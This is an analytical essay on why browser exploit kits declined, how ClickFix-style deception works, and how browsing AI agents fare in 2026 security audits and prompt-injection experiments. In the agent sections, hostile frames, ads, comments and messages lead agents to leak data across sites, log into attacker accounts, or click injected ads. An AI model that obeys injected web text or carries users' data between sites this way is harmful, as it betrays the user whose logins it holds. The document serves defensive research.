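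## What attackers did as browser exploits grew scarce

There is good evidence that browser exploits declined. A common explanation is that browsers became too hard to exploit, so drive-by downloads stopped being profitable and criminals began tricking people instead. If that is right, attackers should be expected to try to trick browsing agents too. But it is less clear that better browsers caused the decline, or that deception replaced exploits rather than existing alongside them from the start.

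### The collapse of 2016

Trend Micro recorded 27 million attacks involving exploit kits in 2015 and 8.8 million in 2016, according to Dark Reading's *Exploit Kit-Based Attacks Decline Dramatically* (2017). The fall was more sudden than the annual totals show. Proofpoint's *Where are the exploits of yesteryear?* reports that by May 2016 activity had dropped 94% from its January high. It recovered slightly later that year, but in early 2017 it was still about a tenth of its level a year earlier. Each company sees only part of the internet's traffic, but that is unlikely to explain a change this large.

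The biggest kit, Angler, accounted for more than 57% of recorded incidents in 2015. Trend Micro counted 3.4 million Angler attacks in the first quarter of 2016 and almost none in the second half. Two other large kits, Nuclear and Neutrino, also shut down that year. The RIG kit took Angler's place at a much lower volume, then declined from April 2017 after two major criminal campaigns stopped using kits, according to Palo Alto Networks' *Decline in Rig Exploit Kit*.

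Drive-by downloads continued. In May 2017, Proofpoint saw some exploit kit operators becoming more active again, and some kits had started to use deception as well as exploits.

### Which causes fit the dates

In early June 2016, Russian authorities announced the arrest of about 50 people over Lurk, a program that stole from bank accounts. The Angler exploit kit stopped at about the same time and did not return. Biasini, a researcher at Cisco, found links between Lurk and a domain registration account connected to many other criminal operations. Trend Micro attributed much of the decline in exploit kits to the arrests.

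But most of the decline seems to have come before the arrests. SecurityWeek reports that Angler's activity had been falling steadily since early April, and the 94% drop that Proofpoint reported was complete by May. Angler's operators may have been winding down because they knew the police were close, so the dates don't rule out police pressure as a cause. Proofpoint's *where have all exploit kits gone* says that Nuclear had also nearly shut down before the arrests, around the time that the security company Check Point analysed its operation in detail. Neutrino closed in September, after Cisco and the domain registrar GoDaddy shut down many of the malvertising campaigns that used it.

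The arrests also don't explain why no other kit grew to Angler's size. Criminals still wanted the service. Loeb (2016) reports that Neutrino's price doubled to $7,000 a month when Angler vanished. Criminals had also recovered from earlier setbacks. Proofpoint's *Is Angler EK Sleeping with the Fishes?* gives the example of the Dridex malware, which spread more widely after an attempted takedown in October 2015 briefly interrupted it.

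Proofpoint's main explanation is faster updates. Kits depended on people who took weeks or months to install fixes. By May 2017, fixes had been available for at least a year for every flaw that the major kits used, so a fully updated computer was safe from them. Kits remained more effective in countries where many people used pirated copies of Windows, which did not receive regular updates. That regional difference is probably the best evidence that updates were a cause, since arresting a kit's operators should have reduced attacks everywhere.

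Websites were already abandoning Flash and Java by May 2016, which would have gradually reduced the number of people a kit could infect. That month, Adobe fixed the newest flaw the kits exploited, which was in Flash. The final removal of Flash came too late to explain the collapse.

Site isolation also came too late, as it reached all desktop Chrome users only in mid-2018. Chrome had a sandbox from 2008, but kits thrived for years afterwards. The sandbox may have helped indirectly as people switched browsers. Unit 42 notes that by May 2017 Internet Explorer 11 and Edge together had only 19% of the desktop market, which left kits with far fewer targets. Chrome also had fast automatic updates, so we can't tell from its growing popularity whether the sandbox or the updates protected people.

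Criminals may also have found better ways to make money. A Proofpoint researcher told Dark Reading that exploit kits no longer gave a reasonable return, and that the volume of malicious email had risen dramatically. Both changes happened at about the same time, so it is unclear from the timing whether criminals switched to email because it made more money or because their kits had stopped working.

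The most likely explanation is that arrests and shutdowns made the collapse sudden, while faster updates and a shrinking number of vulnerable browsers prevented a recovery. Browser hardening therefore accounts for a good part of the decline, but updates probably contributed more than sandboxing did.

### Tracing downloads back to their source

We can't tell whether attackers turned to deception when exploits stopped working without knowing how common deception was before. Two studies monitored real people's traffic on an academic network with tens of thousands of users. The earlier one, *WebWitness* (Nelms, Perdisci and colleagues, 2015), traced malware back through the pages each person had visited before downloading it.

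Their system kept a temporary record of each computer's web requests. When a computer downloaded a Windows program, the system saved the requests that had led up to the download. The researchers had to work out which page had led to which, since a person may have several tabs open at once. A browser often names the previous page when it requests a new one, but it may omit this when a script or plugin makes the request. Using only these names and the redirections that servers sent, the researchers could not fully trace any of the drive-by downloads.

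They therefore added other clues, such as whether one page contained the address of the next, or whether a likely exploit and a program came from the same domain within moments of each other. The software started at the download and followed the strongest link back at each step until it reached a page with nothing before it. The researchers checked 150 paths by hand and found that the software had reconstructed 92% of them correctly.

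Over six months, the team collected 533 different malware samples. Of these, 164 came through drive-by downloads and 41 through deception, while malware already on the computer had fetched the other 328. Malicious ads were on the path to about 25% of the drive-by downloads and 40% of the deceptive ones. Search engines were the most common starting point for both. People hit by a drive-by download had often searched for something ordinary, such as a new car, and clicked on a hacked site in the results. Those who were deceived had more often been looking for pirated films or software.

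The malicious ads mostly appeared on relatively unpopular sites, and only one was on a site in the American top 500. Zarras and colleagues found most malicious ads on the 10,000 most popular sites. The two results are compatible because a site ranked 5,000th is outside the top 500 but within the top 10,000.

In *Towards Measuring and Mitigating Social Engineering Software Download Attacks*, Nelms, Perdisci and colleagues (2016) recorded 35,638 program downloads over two months. They filtered out most updates to existing software, grouped similar downloads and examined a sample from each group by hand. They identified 2,004 deceptive downloads and 26 drive-by downloads.

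Ads led to 80.6% of the deceptive downloads, and another 7.3% began with a search that brought up an ad. Many of the ads came through a few small, disreputable networks. Another 5.7% (115 downloads) began with something a visitor had posted on a website, typically a link among genuine posts on the same subject. A browsing agent that read the discussion would see that link too.

### Why 2,004 against 26 is misleading

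Drive-by downloads made up 80% of the attacks on visitors in the earlier study and about 1% in the later one. Most of that difference comes from what the researchers counted, rather than from a shift to deception. In 2015 they discarded adware, which mainly shows people unwanted ads, but in 2016 they included it along with other unwanted programs. Nearly half of the deceptive downloads offered free software that people wanted, typically bundled with something unwanted.

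Most of the rest involved a false warning, such as that the user's copy of Java was outdated, or a false requirement, such as that the user needed a new video player to watch a film. Antivirus labels identified 2.4% of the false-warning downloads and 3.2% of the false-requirement downloads as malware, about 23 downloads in total, which is close to the 26 drive-by downloads. The true number was probably higher, because antivirus products still failed to recognise at least a quarter of the programs after a month. The researchers also did not count a program as malware if even one product called it adware.

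The two studies therefore can't show how quickly attackers changed methods, but they suggest that deception was common before exploit kits collapsed, and that attackers did not adopt it only because browsers improved. One ad in the 2016 study offered an Ebola warning system, so the researchers probably recorded the traffic around the time of the 2014 outbreak, when exploit kits were still widely used.

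Both studies would have missed downloads that Safe Browsing or another defence had blocked. The earlier one also recorded traffic only at off-peak hours, and people at a university may search for pirated films more than most people do.

The lies changed over time. Fake antivirus warnings, like the one New York Times readers saw in 2009, led to less than 1% of the deceptive downloads in the 2016 study. Nelms and his co-authors attribute the decline to better defences and greater public awareness. By then, 98% of the false warnings were about Flash or Java. Teaching people or agents to recognise one kind of false warning evidently doesn't prepare them for a different kind.

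Nelms and colleagues also built a detector that considers how a download arrived, including the age and popularity of the domains involved, and ignores what the page claims. On new data it caught 91% of the deceptive downloads that came through ads and wrongly flagged 0.5% of harmless downloads. The most useful clue was the age of the domain that supplied the program. A check like this could protect an agent even if the page deceived it. It would work less well when the file came from an old, respectable site that someone had hacked.

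### Malware sites and phishing sites

Google's Safe Browsing figures cover more years than the traffic studies. In 2013, most of the warnings Google showed users were about malware rather than phishing, according to Threatpost. Marketing-Interactive, citing Google's Transparency Report, says that Google has detected more phishing sites than malware sites since 2018, and that it was finding about 40,000 phishing sites a week in January 2020.

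Phishing took the lead about two years after exploit kits collapsed, an order that fits the common account. However, the 2013 figure counts warnings, while the later ones count sites. A site offering a fake update would also normally count as a malware site, even though it depends on deception. Phishing may have grown faster than malware without attracting the same criminals.

Changes in Google's methods could also greatly alter the totals. In January 2008, Google began listing many phishing addresses under a single domain, and its phishing list shrank from 206,000 sites to 13,000. The figures also can't show what has happened recently, because Google archived its malware page in April 2020 and last updated the charts on the archived overview page in September 2023.

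### Visitors who run the command themselves

Fake updates outlasted the exploit kits, and the SocGholish group was still using them when police took down its servers in June 2026. In a newer technique, which security companies call ClickFix, attackers show the visitor a false error message, a fake test to prove they are human or a fake browser update, then persuade them to run a command that installs malware. Netskope Threat Labs' *ClickFix* explains that this gets past the browser's sandbox because the user runs the command.

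ClickFix accounted for 47% of the 2025 cases in which Microsoft's Defender Experts team looked at how an attacker first got in, according to The Hacker News' *17,000 URLs Reveal How ClickFix Turns Trusted Websites Into Malware Traps* (2026). The Hacker News' *Threat Actors Don’t Want Better Attacks. They Want Repeatable Ones* (2026) describes the same percentage as a share of the attacks in Microsoft's notifications. Either way, the figure covers attacks that Microsoft's specialists dealt with, not all infections.

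ReliaQuest, another security company, also found ClickFix to be the leading way of delivering malware, according to *ClickFix Now Cybercriminals' Favorite Malware Delivery Technique* (Palmer, 2026). Netskope Threat Labs' *Threat Stats* ranked it first in October 2026 by the number of customers it had reached over 28 days, even though Netskope also recorded a 31% fall from one period to the next. All these companies sell protection, but their agreement is fairly good evidence that the technique is very common, at least against businesses.

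None of these figures separates fake updates from other lures, and the categories overlap because a ClickFix page can pose as an update.

### Will exploits stay scarce?

Attackers can still break into browsers, but they now seem to do so less often. In *Look What You Made Us Patch*, Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026) counted 90 zero-days, or flaws that attackers exploited before a fix was public, in 2025. Fewer than 10% were in browsers, a marked drop from 2021 and 2022. The researchers, who work for Google, take this as a sign that browser hardening is working. They add that attackers have become better at hiding, so some browser attacks may have gone unnoticed.

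The sandbox escapes found in 2025 are another sign of progress. Each depended on a component of a particular operating system or piece of hardware, rather than a general weakness in the browser's sandbox, which makes an exploit harder to use against everyone who loads an ad. Companies that sell surveillance tools were responsible for more of the year's zero-days, across all products, than traditional state spies. Their customers can pay for exploits that would be too expensive for someone spreading adware.

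AI could change those costs. *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that more than 100,000 software flaws had been recorded in 2026 by mid-November. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) gives a count of 100,222 from the security company VulnCheck and 97,664 from another tracker, up from its own count of 48,150 for all of 2025. A VulnCheck researcher attributes most of what the company is seeing to people using AI to search for flaws.

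According to VulnCheck, the share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed at about 1.4%. But the total number of flaws has doubled, so the number exploited has too. VulnCheck has listed 1,363 exploited flaws for 2026, whereas 1.4% of the 2025 total would be about 670. The median time from a flaw's publication to its exploitation also fell, from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026.

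Google counts differently and gets much smaller numbers, but they are also rising. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that the company's researchers found 141 exploited flaws from January to August, compared with 127 in all of 2025. The researchers attribute the increase to attacks on flaws that already had a fix, not to a surge in zero-days. In one case, an AI system found a flaw in business software, and attackers were exploiting it within four days of its disclosure.

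Exploit kits also relied on flaws that already had fixes, so quick updates should still protect most people. But some Chrome users take more than four days to restart the browser. Attackers have also begun to use AI to find new flaws. beSpacific's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* quotes a report that Google stopped a group that had found a zero-day with an AI model and planned to exploit it on a large scale.

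So far, though, AI has helped people find flaws more than it has helped them attack, according to a VulnCheck researcher cited in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026). More people are also publishing sample exploits, but VulnCheck rejects these most often for containing no exploit code, according to *Death By 20,000 PoCs* (Peterson, 2026).

Mass attacks through browser flaws will probably stay rare as long as updates reach people before attackers can turn a published fix into a working exploit. AI is shortening the time attackers need, and Google has responded by releasing Chrome updates more often. Websites may be in more danger than browsers, because many site owners never update their software.

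### Whoever holds the authority

The evidence suggests that as browsers contained hostile code better and fixed flaws faster, attacks that relied on the visitor's own authority remained cheap to run, and one of them is now among the most common ways to deliver malware. It doesn't show that better browsers created the trade in deception, which was already large when exploit kits were at their peak.

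A browsing agent can do some of the things its user can, so attackers have the same reason to give it instructions. An agent that can't run commands on the computer can't follow a ClickFix page's instructions, but if it can send email or make payments, an attacker can ask it to do that instead.

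## Audits of how browsing agents treat boundaries between sites

A browsing agent can usually act on every site where its user is logged in, so an attacker who controls text on one of those sites has good reason to try to make the agent act on the others. Browsers use the same-origin policy and site isolation to protect sites from hostile code on other sites. In early 2026, two teams of auditors checked whether anything comparable stops an agent from acting across sites in this way.

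### What seven products let their agents do

Roesner and Kohlbrenner, computer scientists at the University of Washington, ran their tests in late January and early February 2026 and presented the results that April. They tested Brave Leo AI, ChatGPT Atlas, Chrome with Gemini, Anthropic's Claude for Chrome, Microsoft Edge with Copilot, Firefox AI Mode and Perplexity Comet. They ran Atlas both with and without Agent Mode, which lets it click and type for the user.

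The researchers built harmless pages on two domains and gave each page its own fact about the same imaginary person. They embedded some pages inside others and opened some in separate tabs. They then asked each agent about the person, and the facts in its answer showed which pages it had read. In another test, they asked the agent to do whatever a page told it to do.

| Product | Reads frames from other sites | Reads tabs from other sites | Types into a page when the user asks | Types what the page asks for |
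|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brave Leo AI | No | With permission | No | No |
| ChatGPT Atlas | No | Through chat memory | With permission | With permission |
| ChatGPT Atlas, Agent Mode | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | With permission | Yes, in auto browse | No |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | With permission | Yes | No |
| Edge with Copilot | No | Yes | No | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No | No |
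| Perplexity Comet | Yes | No | Yes, except passwords | No |

A "yes" in the table is stronger evidence than a "no". One success was enough for a "yes", while a "no" means that the agent failed in at least three more attempts, each in a new chat. The tests often couldn't establish whether an agent was unable to do something or its model had merely refused, and a model that refuses three times might still comply in a later attempt.

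None of the products separated embedded frames by origin, as browsers do. Each agent either read frames from any origin or ignored all of them, including frames from the page's own site. Edge's agent seemed not to detect frames at all, but it read every open tab without restriction. Firefox was the most restrictive, giving its agent the text of the outer page in a fixed format and letting it do little except summarise it.

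Claude for Chrome had the most power because it is a browser extension that can run its own scripts in any page, including inside frames from other sites. Both it and Atlas in Agent Mode could also read a password that the page displayed only as dots.

### An ad that can read the page around it

A cross-site attack needs an agent that can read one site's content and pass it to another, and a prompt injection that makes it do so. Roesner and Kohlbrenner carried out the whole attack on Atlas in Agent Mode. When they asked the agent to summarize a page, it included text from a frame belonging to another site and put the summary where the attacking page could collect it.

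In that version, the attack came from the outer page. This would have limited use today because banks and similar sites usually refuse to load inside other pages, or load without the user's login. But the attack also worked in the opposite direction, with a hostile frame, in the same position as an ordinary ad, taking content from the page around it. The University of Washington compares this to an ad on an email site taking information from the user's emails. Even a properly framed ad could gain access to the whole page through an agent that reads the frame and follows its instructions.

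The demonstration shows what could happen once an injection works. It used a simplified injection on the researchers' own test pages, so it doesn't show how easily an attacker could do this through a real ad network.

Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Comet met the same preconditions, since they read frames from other sites and could type into pages. The researchers did not find a working injection for these three, but they tried only simple ones. In June 2026, Wang and colleagues used injected text to make Comet and Atlas carry private data from one site to another. Comet's refusal of the earlier, simple injections was therefore not good evidence that it kept sites apart.

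Roesner and Kohlbrenner conclude that the same-origin policy in products like these is only as strong as the agent's resistance to prompt injection. An attacker can keep rewording an injected request until the agent complies.

An agent's memory creates another problem, because several products save past conversations and draw on them later. Near the end of the tests, Comet answered a question about the imaginary person by combining facts from pages on different sites. Roesner and Kohlbrenner give the example of a phishing page that lists a false phone number for the user's bank. The agent might recognise the page as a fake at the time, but later recall the number without its source. This attack wouldn't depend on the agent obeying an instruction, so training it to ignore injected instructions would not be enough.

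Data can also cross between sites without an attacker. Wang and colleagues put private pages, such as a user's email, in frames on other sites' pages. They asked BrowserOS, an open-source agentic browser, to summarise the whole page and write the summary into a text box on it. BrowserOS put the private data in the text box every time. This is weak evidence about ordinary browsing, because summarising the whole page almost required including the private data. They saw no leaks when the agent visited the two sites one after the other and neither contained an injection.

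Microsoft partly funded the Washington research through gifts, and the researchers rank Edge among the safer products, but others can check that ranking because the test pages and prompts are public. In their paper, Roesner and Kohlbrenner recommended that people avoid agentic browsers for now. They later advised the public to proceed with caution.

### Old attacks made from text

Trail of Bits audited several agentic browsers and published its findings in January 2026. It did not name the products because the vendors declined coordinated disclosure, in which researchers and a company agree on when to publish a flaw, so readers can't tell which products had each problem or whether the vendors have since fixed it.

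The company divides an agentic browser's surroundings into four trust zones, which are areas that should exchange data only under some control:

- the chat context, which holds the conversation and whatever the agent is working on
- third-party servers, where the language model usually runs
- browsing origins, meaning each website with the data it holds about the user
- the external network, which includes attackers' sites and files

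An agent has to move data between these zones to be useful. For example, it can't summarise a page without bringing the page's text into the chat. But these transfers can combine to let an attacker steal private data. Hostile text enters the chat, the agent fetches data from a site where the user is logged in, and it then sends that data out in a web request. Blocking any one of these steps would prevent the theft, even if the hostile text still influenced the agent.

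Trail of Bits compares its attacks to two older ones, one of which is cross-site scripting. In the mildest example, a doctored document led an agent to state that Yuri Gagarin was the first man on the moon. In a more serious example, the auditors sent a hostile direct message on Instagram. When the recipient asked the agent to summarise the page or the latest message, the agent leaked contacts' names or parts of other messages. This resembles persistent cross-site scripting, in which a site stores an attacker's content and shows it to other people.

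The audit's findings can also be compared with cross-site request forgery, in which a hostile page makes the browser send a request to a second site where the visitor is logged in. The browser attaches the visitor's cookies, so the second site treats the request as genuine. Agents in the audit also reused the user's cookies, and hostile text could direct them to a service where the user was logged in. The attack on agents is worse in that the agent can read the second site's reply and pass it on, whereas the same-origin policy normally stops a hostile page from reading it.

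The auditors also got an agent to log the user into an account the attacker controlled. A user who didn't notice could save private information there. Restricting which addresses an agent could contact did not reliably prevent leaks, because the auditors found ways to send data through allowed services.

Both audits show that an attacker could get from one site to another in the versions tested, but they don't measure how often anyone has done so. The auditors attacked their own test pages and accounts and did not search the web for hostile pages or look for victims, so even a path that works every time in an audit may have no real victims yet.

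### Browsers that are behind on patches

Trail of Bits also found that many agentic browsers used versions of Chromium that were weeks or months behind on security patches. This brings back the unpatched software that exploit kits depended on. An injection could send the agent to a page that exploits an unpatched flaw, without the user visiting the page or clicking anything. The attacker would then control part of the browser as well as the agent.

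The audit gives no product names, version numbers or counts for this finding, so it's unclear how common the delay was or whether it has continued. Such delays have become more dangerous because each update now fixes so many flaws. Google (2026) listed 327 security fixes in a single update to Chrome 152 in August, although many of the bugs would be difficult to exploit. At Google's planned pace of a major release every two weeks, a browser two months behind lacks the fixes from about four releases.

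Patch lag mainly concerns companies that build their own browsers from Chromium. Claude for Chrome runs inside Chrome, so it benefits from Chrome's updates. Patch lag is also the easiest of the auditors' findings to correct, because the fixes already exist and the companies only have to deliver them faster.

### Chrome's design, followed through a shopping task

Shortly before the audits, Google published a security design for browsing agents, *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025). The design assumes that hostile text may influence the model that reads web pages, so it limits what that model can see and do.

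Suppose a user asks the agent to find the ingredients for a cake on recipes.example and put them in a shopping cart at grocer.example. Under the full design, the task would go roughly as follows:

1. A gating function, which decides which origins the task needs, puts recipes.example on a read-only list. It puts grocer.example on a read-writable list, which lets the agent click and type there too. The function doesn't see the pages' content, so a page can't directly persuade it to add another site.
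2. Chrome withholds content from origins on neither list. If the recipe page has an ad in a frame from an unrelated origin, the user sees the ad but the model does not.
3. The main model, called the planner, reads the recipe and proposes an action, such as searching the grocer's site for flour.
4. A separate model, the User Alignment Critic, checks whether the action serves the user's request. It sees a description of the action but not the web page. If it rejects the action, the planner has to try something else, and after repeated failures the planner can hand control back to the user.
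5. When the cart is ready, the agent is supposed to stop and ask the user to approve the purchase or complete it.

Chrome also asks for confirmation before the agent opens certain sensitive sites, such as banks, or signs in with a saved password. It checks pages for signs of prompt injection as the agent reads them. Chrome allows web addresses written by the planner only if they are already known and public, because a made-up address could contain private data.

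Now suppose a comment under the recipe contains an instruction to open the user's email. The planner might follow it, but the email site is on neither list. The gating function should refuse to add the site, and the critic should flag reading email as unrelated to buying flour. The browser can enforce the lists in code, but deciding what belongs on them takes judgment. Roesner and Kohlbrenner say it is unclear how Chrome determines which origins are relevant, or how well this process withstands malicious input.

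The lists also can't stop hostile text that asks for something within the user's task. A comment could recommend an expensive brand of flour, and adding it to the cart would look like ordinary shopping to the critic. The user would have to notice the brand before paying.

Withholding unrelated frames is probably the design's most useful defence against malvertising, because it works even if nobody recognises the ad as hostile. But it depends on the ad having a different origin from the page. The ads that Adalytics found in unrestricted frames shared the page's origin, so a filter based on origin would treat them as part of the newspaper or recipe site.

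### What Google actually released

Parker says that the first version tracked only the read-writable list, and that Google would adjust the system after seeing how it affected users' tasks. On 16 January, before the agent's release to preview users, Bawa (2026) wrote in *Q4 2025 Summary from Chrome Security* that the defences were still being built.

The agent, called auto browse, launched on 28 January. Bloomberg's *Google Chrome’s AI Agent Can Now Browse Web on Behalf of Users* (2026) gives the example of comparing prices across airline and hotel websites, which requires an agent to work on many origins. Android Authority's *Chrome's latest feature lets you put your web browsing on autopilot* (2026) reports that auto browse was initially a preview for US subscribers to two of Google's AI plans.

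Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested Chrome at about the same time and found that its agent could read frames from other origins. This suggests that Google had not yet fully implemented the plan to withhold them, but doesn't prove it, because the test questions were about the framed content and a working filter might have let it through as relevant.

By April, according to Bawa, Google was tuning the defences based on real use and had built more sets of attacks to test them. In August, *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026) described a system that still included the critic, the limit to relevant origins and the user's approval. Google had also begun marking the agent's page visits in the browser's history, and it offered businesses controls on the data that agents handle. Berschadski doesn't mention a separate read-only list, so it is unclear whether Google has added one.

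One of the business controls stops an agent from reaching data that its user is not allowed to see. This does little to solve the confused deputy problem, because a hijacked agent can still do a lot of harm with the access its user already has.

According to a comment in Chromium's source code, when the agent tries to open an address that fails the origin check, Chrome should either block it or ask the user. The agent may ask the user to take over for some final steps, such as completing a payment, accepting terms of service or creating an account. Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* warns that these safeguards do not protect against every risk.

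### The same task under a stricter rule

Trail of Bits proposes extending the same-origin policy to agents with a rule that doesn't depend on a model's judgment. The browser would list the origin of every page and file the agent loaded during a chat. The agent could send requests anywhere while the list was empty, and only to the listed origin when there was one. It could send no requests once the list had two or more origins, because nobody could tell which one had influenced the model.

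In the shopping task, the list is empty at first, so the agent can open recipes.example, which puts one origin on the list. The agent can then turn to the next page of the recipe, but it can't open grocer.example. Giving the agent both pages at the start wouldn't help, because the list would then contain two origins and the agent could not add flour to the cart.

The rule would stop the comment from sending the agent to the user's email, no matter how persuasive it was. It would also block the user's legitimate request. The user could still approve the transfer by copying the ingredients into a new chat and asking the agent to buy them at grocer.example.

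For tasks like this one, the approach seems less flexible than Trail of Bits claims. Parker thinks agents by their nature have to work across sites. Even shopping at one grocer could fail if the checkout page had a different origin. Trail of Bits would also allow a web search only when the list was empty, and would treat the results as coming from several origins. As written, the rule would prevent an agent from searching for a cake recipe and then opening a result.

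The proposal also doesn't specify how to count embedded frames. If each frame's origin went on the list, a single framed ad could stop the agent from doing anything further on a news site. If frames were left off, the agent would treat the ad's text as coming from the news site itself.

The rule also wouldn't prevent every attack in the company's own audit. The auditors found that an agent able to use Instagram's chat could send the stolen information through it, so the hostile Instagram message could still cause harm. The whole attack would happen within one origin, and a boundary between sites can't protect users of the same site from each other.

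Trail of Bits recommends that products needing a quick fix run the agent's tools in a separate browser without the user's logins. This resembles Hardy's remedy for the confused deputy. The user could log in again for a particular task, though this would be less convenient.

A longer-term option is CaMeL, a research system from Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich that partly inspired Chrome's critic. One model plans the task from the user's request without ever reading untrusted content, while another reads that content but can't use tools. The system also records where each piece of data came from and who may receive it, and checks those records before acting. It could then refuse to email a confidential document to a stranger, even if hostile text included an instruction to do so.

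### Asking the user about each transfer

Wang and colleagues built a defence called SOPGuard that allows tasks across several sites but asks the user before data crosses between them. SOPGuard labels whatever the agent reads with its origin, and anything the agent writes using that data inherits the label. In the shopping task, "flour" would carry the label recipes.example. When the agent tried to type it into the search box at grocer.example, SOPGuard would detect the mismatch and ask the user for permission.

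The researchers added SOPGuard to BrowserOS, and the rate of unauthorised transfers in their benchmark fell to zero. The agent completed about as many ordinary tasks as before, though tasks took 2 to 6% longer. A transfer that the user approves no longer counts as a violation, so the results don't show that users would reject a hostile one.

Someone buying ten ingredients might have to approve ten harmless transfers and then approve an eleventh without reading it. Roesner and Kohlbrenner warn that frequent permission requests make people pay less attention. As with browser warnings, whether people read the requests probably depends largely on how rare they are and how often they matter.

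Chrome's design prompts the user less often because a model checks most actions first. This is more convenient, but it relies on the model to detect any transfer the user would have refused.

### How the vendors responded

Roesner and Kohlbrenner gave every vendor more than 60 days' notice before publishing. The University of Washington reports that the researchers had good exchanges with Google, Microsoft and Brave. OpenAI and Perplexity declined the report, while Anthropic and Firefox did not respond.

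On 6 May, Anthropic updated its Chrome extension to ask for permission before sensitive actions. The security company LayerX got around the change within three hours, according to the newsletter AI Central. In June, LayerX tested six AI browsing tools and got all of them to leak data. Most of the vendors had not fixed the problem by the end of the month (Horne, 2026, *AI browsers were tricked into revealing passwords with a shockingly simple approach*). In August, the security company Zenity Labs demonstrated attacks on five agentic browsers, and some vendors declined to issue patches, according to Callahan, writing for the news site Forkast.

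OpenAI declined the Washington report because it lacked a complete prompt injection attack. Browser makers generally don't require a complete attack, and they treat a sandbox escape as a security flaw even though an attacker needs a second flaw to exploit it. Google's policy for its agent is closer to theirs, offering up to $20,000 to researchers who demonstrate a breach of the agent's security boundaries. Since new injections keep appearing, it makes sense to limit what a hijacked agent can reach without waiting for proof that someone can hijack it.

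## Experiments that put hostile ads and text before agents

Audits show what an attacker could reach through a hijacked agent, but not how hard it is to hijack one. Researchers measure that by putting hostile content in front of agents many times and recording the attack success rate. Published rates range from 0% to 100%. The highest rates mostly come from models that are now old, so some of the range reflects progress, but much of it comes from differences between the tests.

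### An ad slot and nothing else

The experiment closest to malvertising is *AdInject* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, May 2025). *AdInject* assumed an attacker who could only place an ad. The ad could contain text, images and a link, but no code. The attacker did not know which agent would load the page or what its user had asked for, and could not watch the agent and adjust the ad.

The researchers counted an attack as successful if the agent clicked on the ad. They reasoned that misleading the agent further would be fairly easy because the attacker would control the linked page. They did not measure that second step, though, and an agent that has only clicked on an ad has not yet leaked or bought anything.

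The researchers used 72 tasks from one public benchmark and 43 from another, with agents built mostly on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Claude 3.7. The click rate ranged from 22% for UI-TARS, a small model built to operate computers, to 96% for GPT-4o. It exceeded 60% in 17 of the 30 combinations of agent, task set and page format. When the researchers put an ordinary coffee ad in the same slot, the two models they checked never clicked on it, so the hostile content caused the clicks.

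Agents clicked larger pop-ups much more often. In one set of tests, GPT-4o clicked 94% of the time when a pop-up filled 8% of the screen and 38% of the time when it was half that size. Click rates for banners and sidebar ads fell in between. The agents generally completed about as many tasks as they did without the ad, so a user who looked only at the result might not have noticed anything wrong.

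General warnings helped very little. GPT-4o still clicked more than 92% of the time after the researchers told it to beware of distractions or to leave ads alone. A warning about the specific trick, which a real defender would rarely know in advance, lowered the rate to 57% when it appeared next to the user's request, but only to 89% when it appeared in the agent's standing instructions.

The experiment also left out the advertising system. The researchers ran their own ad server and inserted each ad directly into the page, so no network vetted the ads and no iframe separated them from the rest of the page. Some of the products that Roesner and Kohlbrenner audited ignore frames and might never have read a real framed ad, although an agent that works from screenshots probably would have.

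### Content that any user could post

*Mind the Web* (Shapira, Gandhi and colleagues, June 2025) studied attacks that required the agent to do something harmful, not just click. The attacker could post a comment or review, place an ad, or edit a shared document, but could not run code or see the agent's reasoning. The user gave the agent an innocent task and then left it alone.

The researchers tested four agents: OpenAI's Operator, Browser Use, Do Browser and OpenOperator. They tried nine kinds of attack, including turning on the user's camera, stealing files, leaking passwords and posting under the user's name. The attacks' success rates ranged from 80% to 100%.

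The possible attacks depended on where the agent ran. An agent installed as a browser extension shared the user's logins and permissions, while others ran on a remote machine with no access to the user's files. The camera attack required an extension and a user who had already let the website use the camera. The high rates presumably apply only when such conditions held, and many users would not have met all of them.

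Both of these 2025 experiments tested agents that developers have since replaced. They are still evidence that an attacker needs very little access, but their percentages are a poor guide to current products.

### Detecting hostile pages

One response is to put a filter between the web and the agent. *BrowseSafe* (Zhang, Tenenholtz and colleagues, November 2025) presents such a filter and a benchmark for testing it and its competitors. Perplexity, the maker of Comet, hosts both.

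Many earlier benchmarks used short, simple injections, which are easier to spot than a few hostile words in a long, messy web page. *BrowseSafe* generated 14,719 realistic pages, some hostile and some harmless, from 100,000 anonymised records of what a real browsing agent had read. It set aside 3,680 of the pages for testing. Even the harmless pages contained material that resembled an attack, so a filter could not do well just by looking for suspicious phrases.

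The team evaluated more than 20 models. Its own filter performed best, and even the most capable general models remained vulnerable to the attacks. Models that reason at length may detect more attacks, but they take longer, a serious drawback when an agent has to check every page it opens.

A good result on a benchmark like this may not carry over to ordinary browsing, where hostile pages are much rarer. Suppose, purely for illustration, that one page in 10,000 is hostile, and that a filter catches 95% of hostile pages and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. In a million pages, the filter would catch 95 of the 100 hostile ones and flag about 10,000 harmless ones. If it blocked every flagged page, the agent would fail at many ordinary tasks. Asking the user about each one would bring back the problem of frequent permission requests.

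The training and test pages also came from the same process, so the filter has an advantage on the test pages that it would not have against a new kind of attack.

### Developers' results in 2026

Newer models resist injections much better, at least in their developers' own tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published in September for Claude Fable 5.1, gives results for 110 browsing scenarios. Testers developed the attacks against an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, then ran them ten times per scenario against newer ones. A program checked whether the agent had done what the attacker wanted.

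| Model | Success without safeguards | Scenarios with a success | Success with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 6.04% | 18 of 110 | 0.09% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2.64% | 10 of 110 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.09% | 7 of 110 | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.28% | 2 of 110 | 0% |

The safeguards in the last column check incoming content for injections and separately check the agent's actions before it carries them out, so an attack has to get past both checks.

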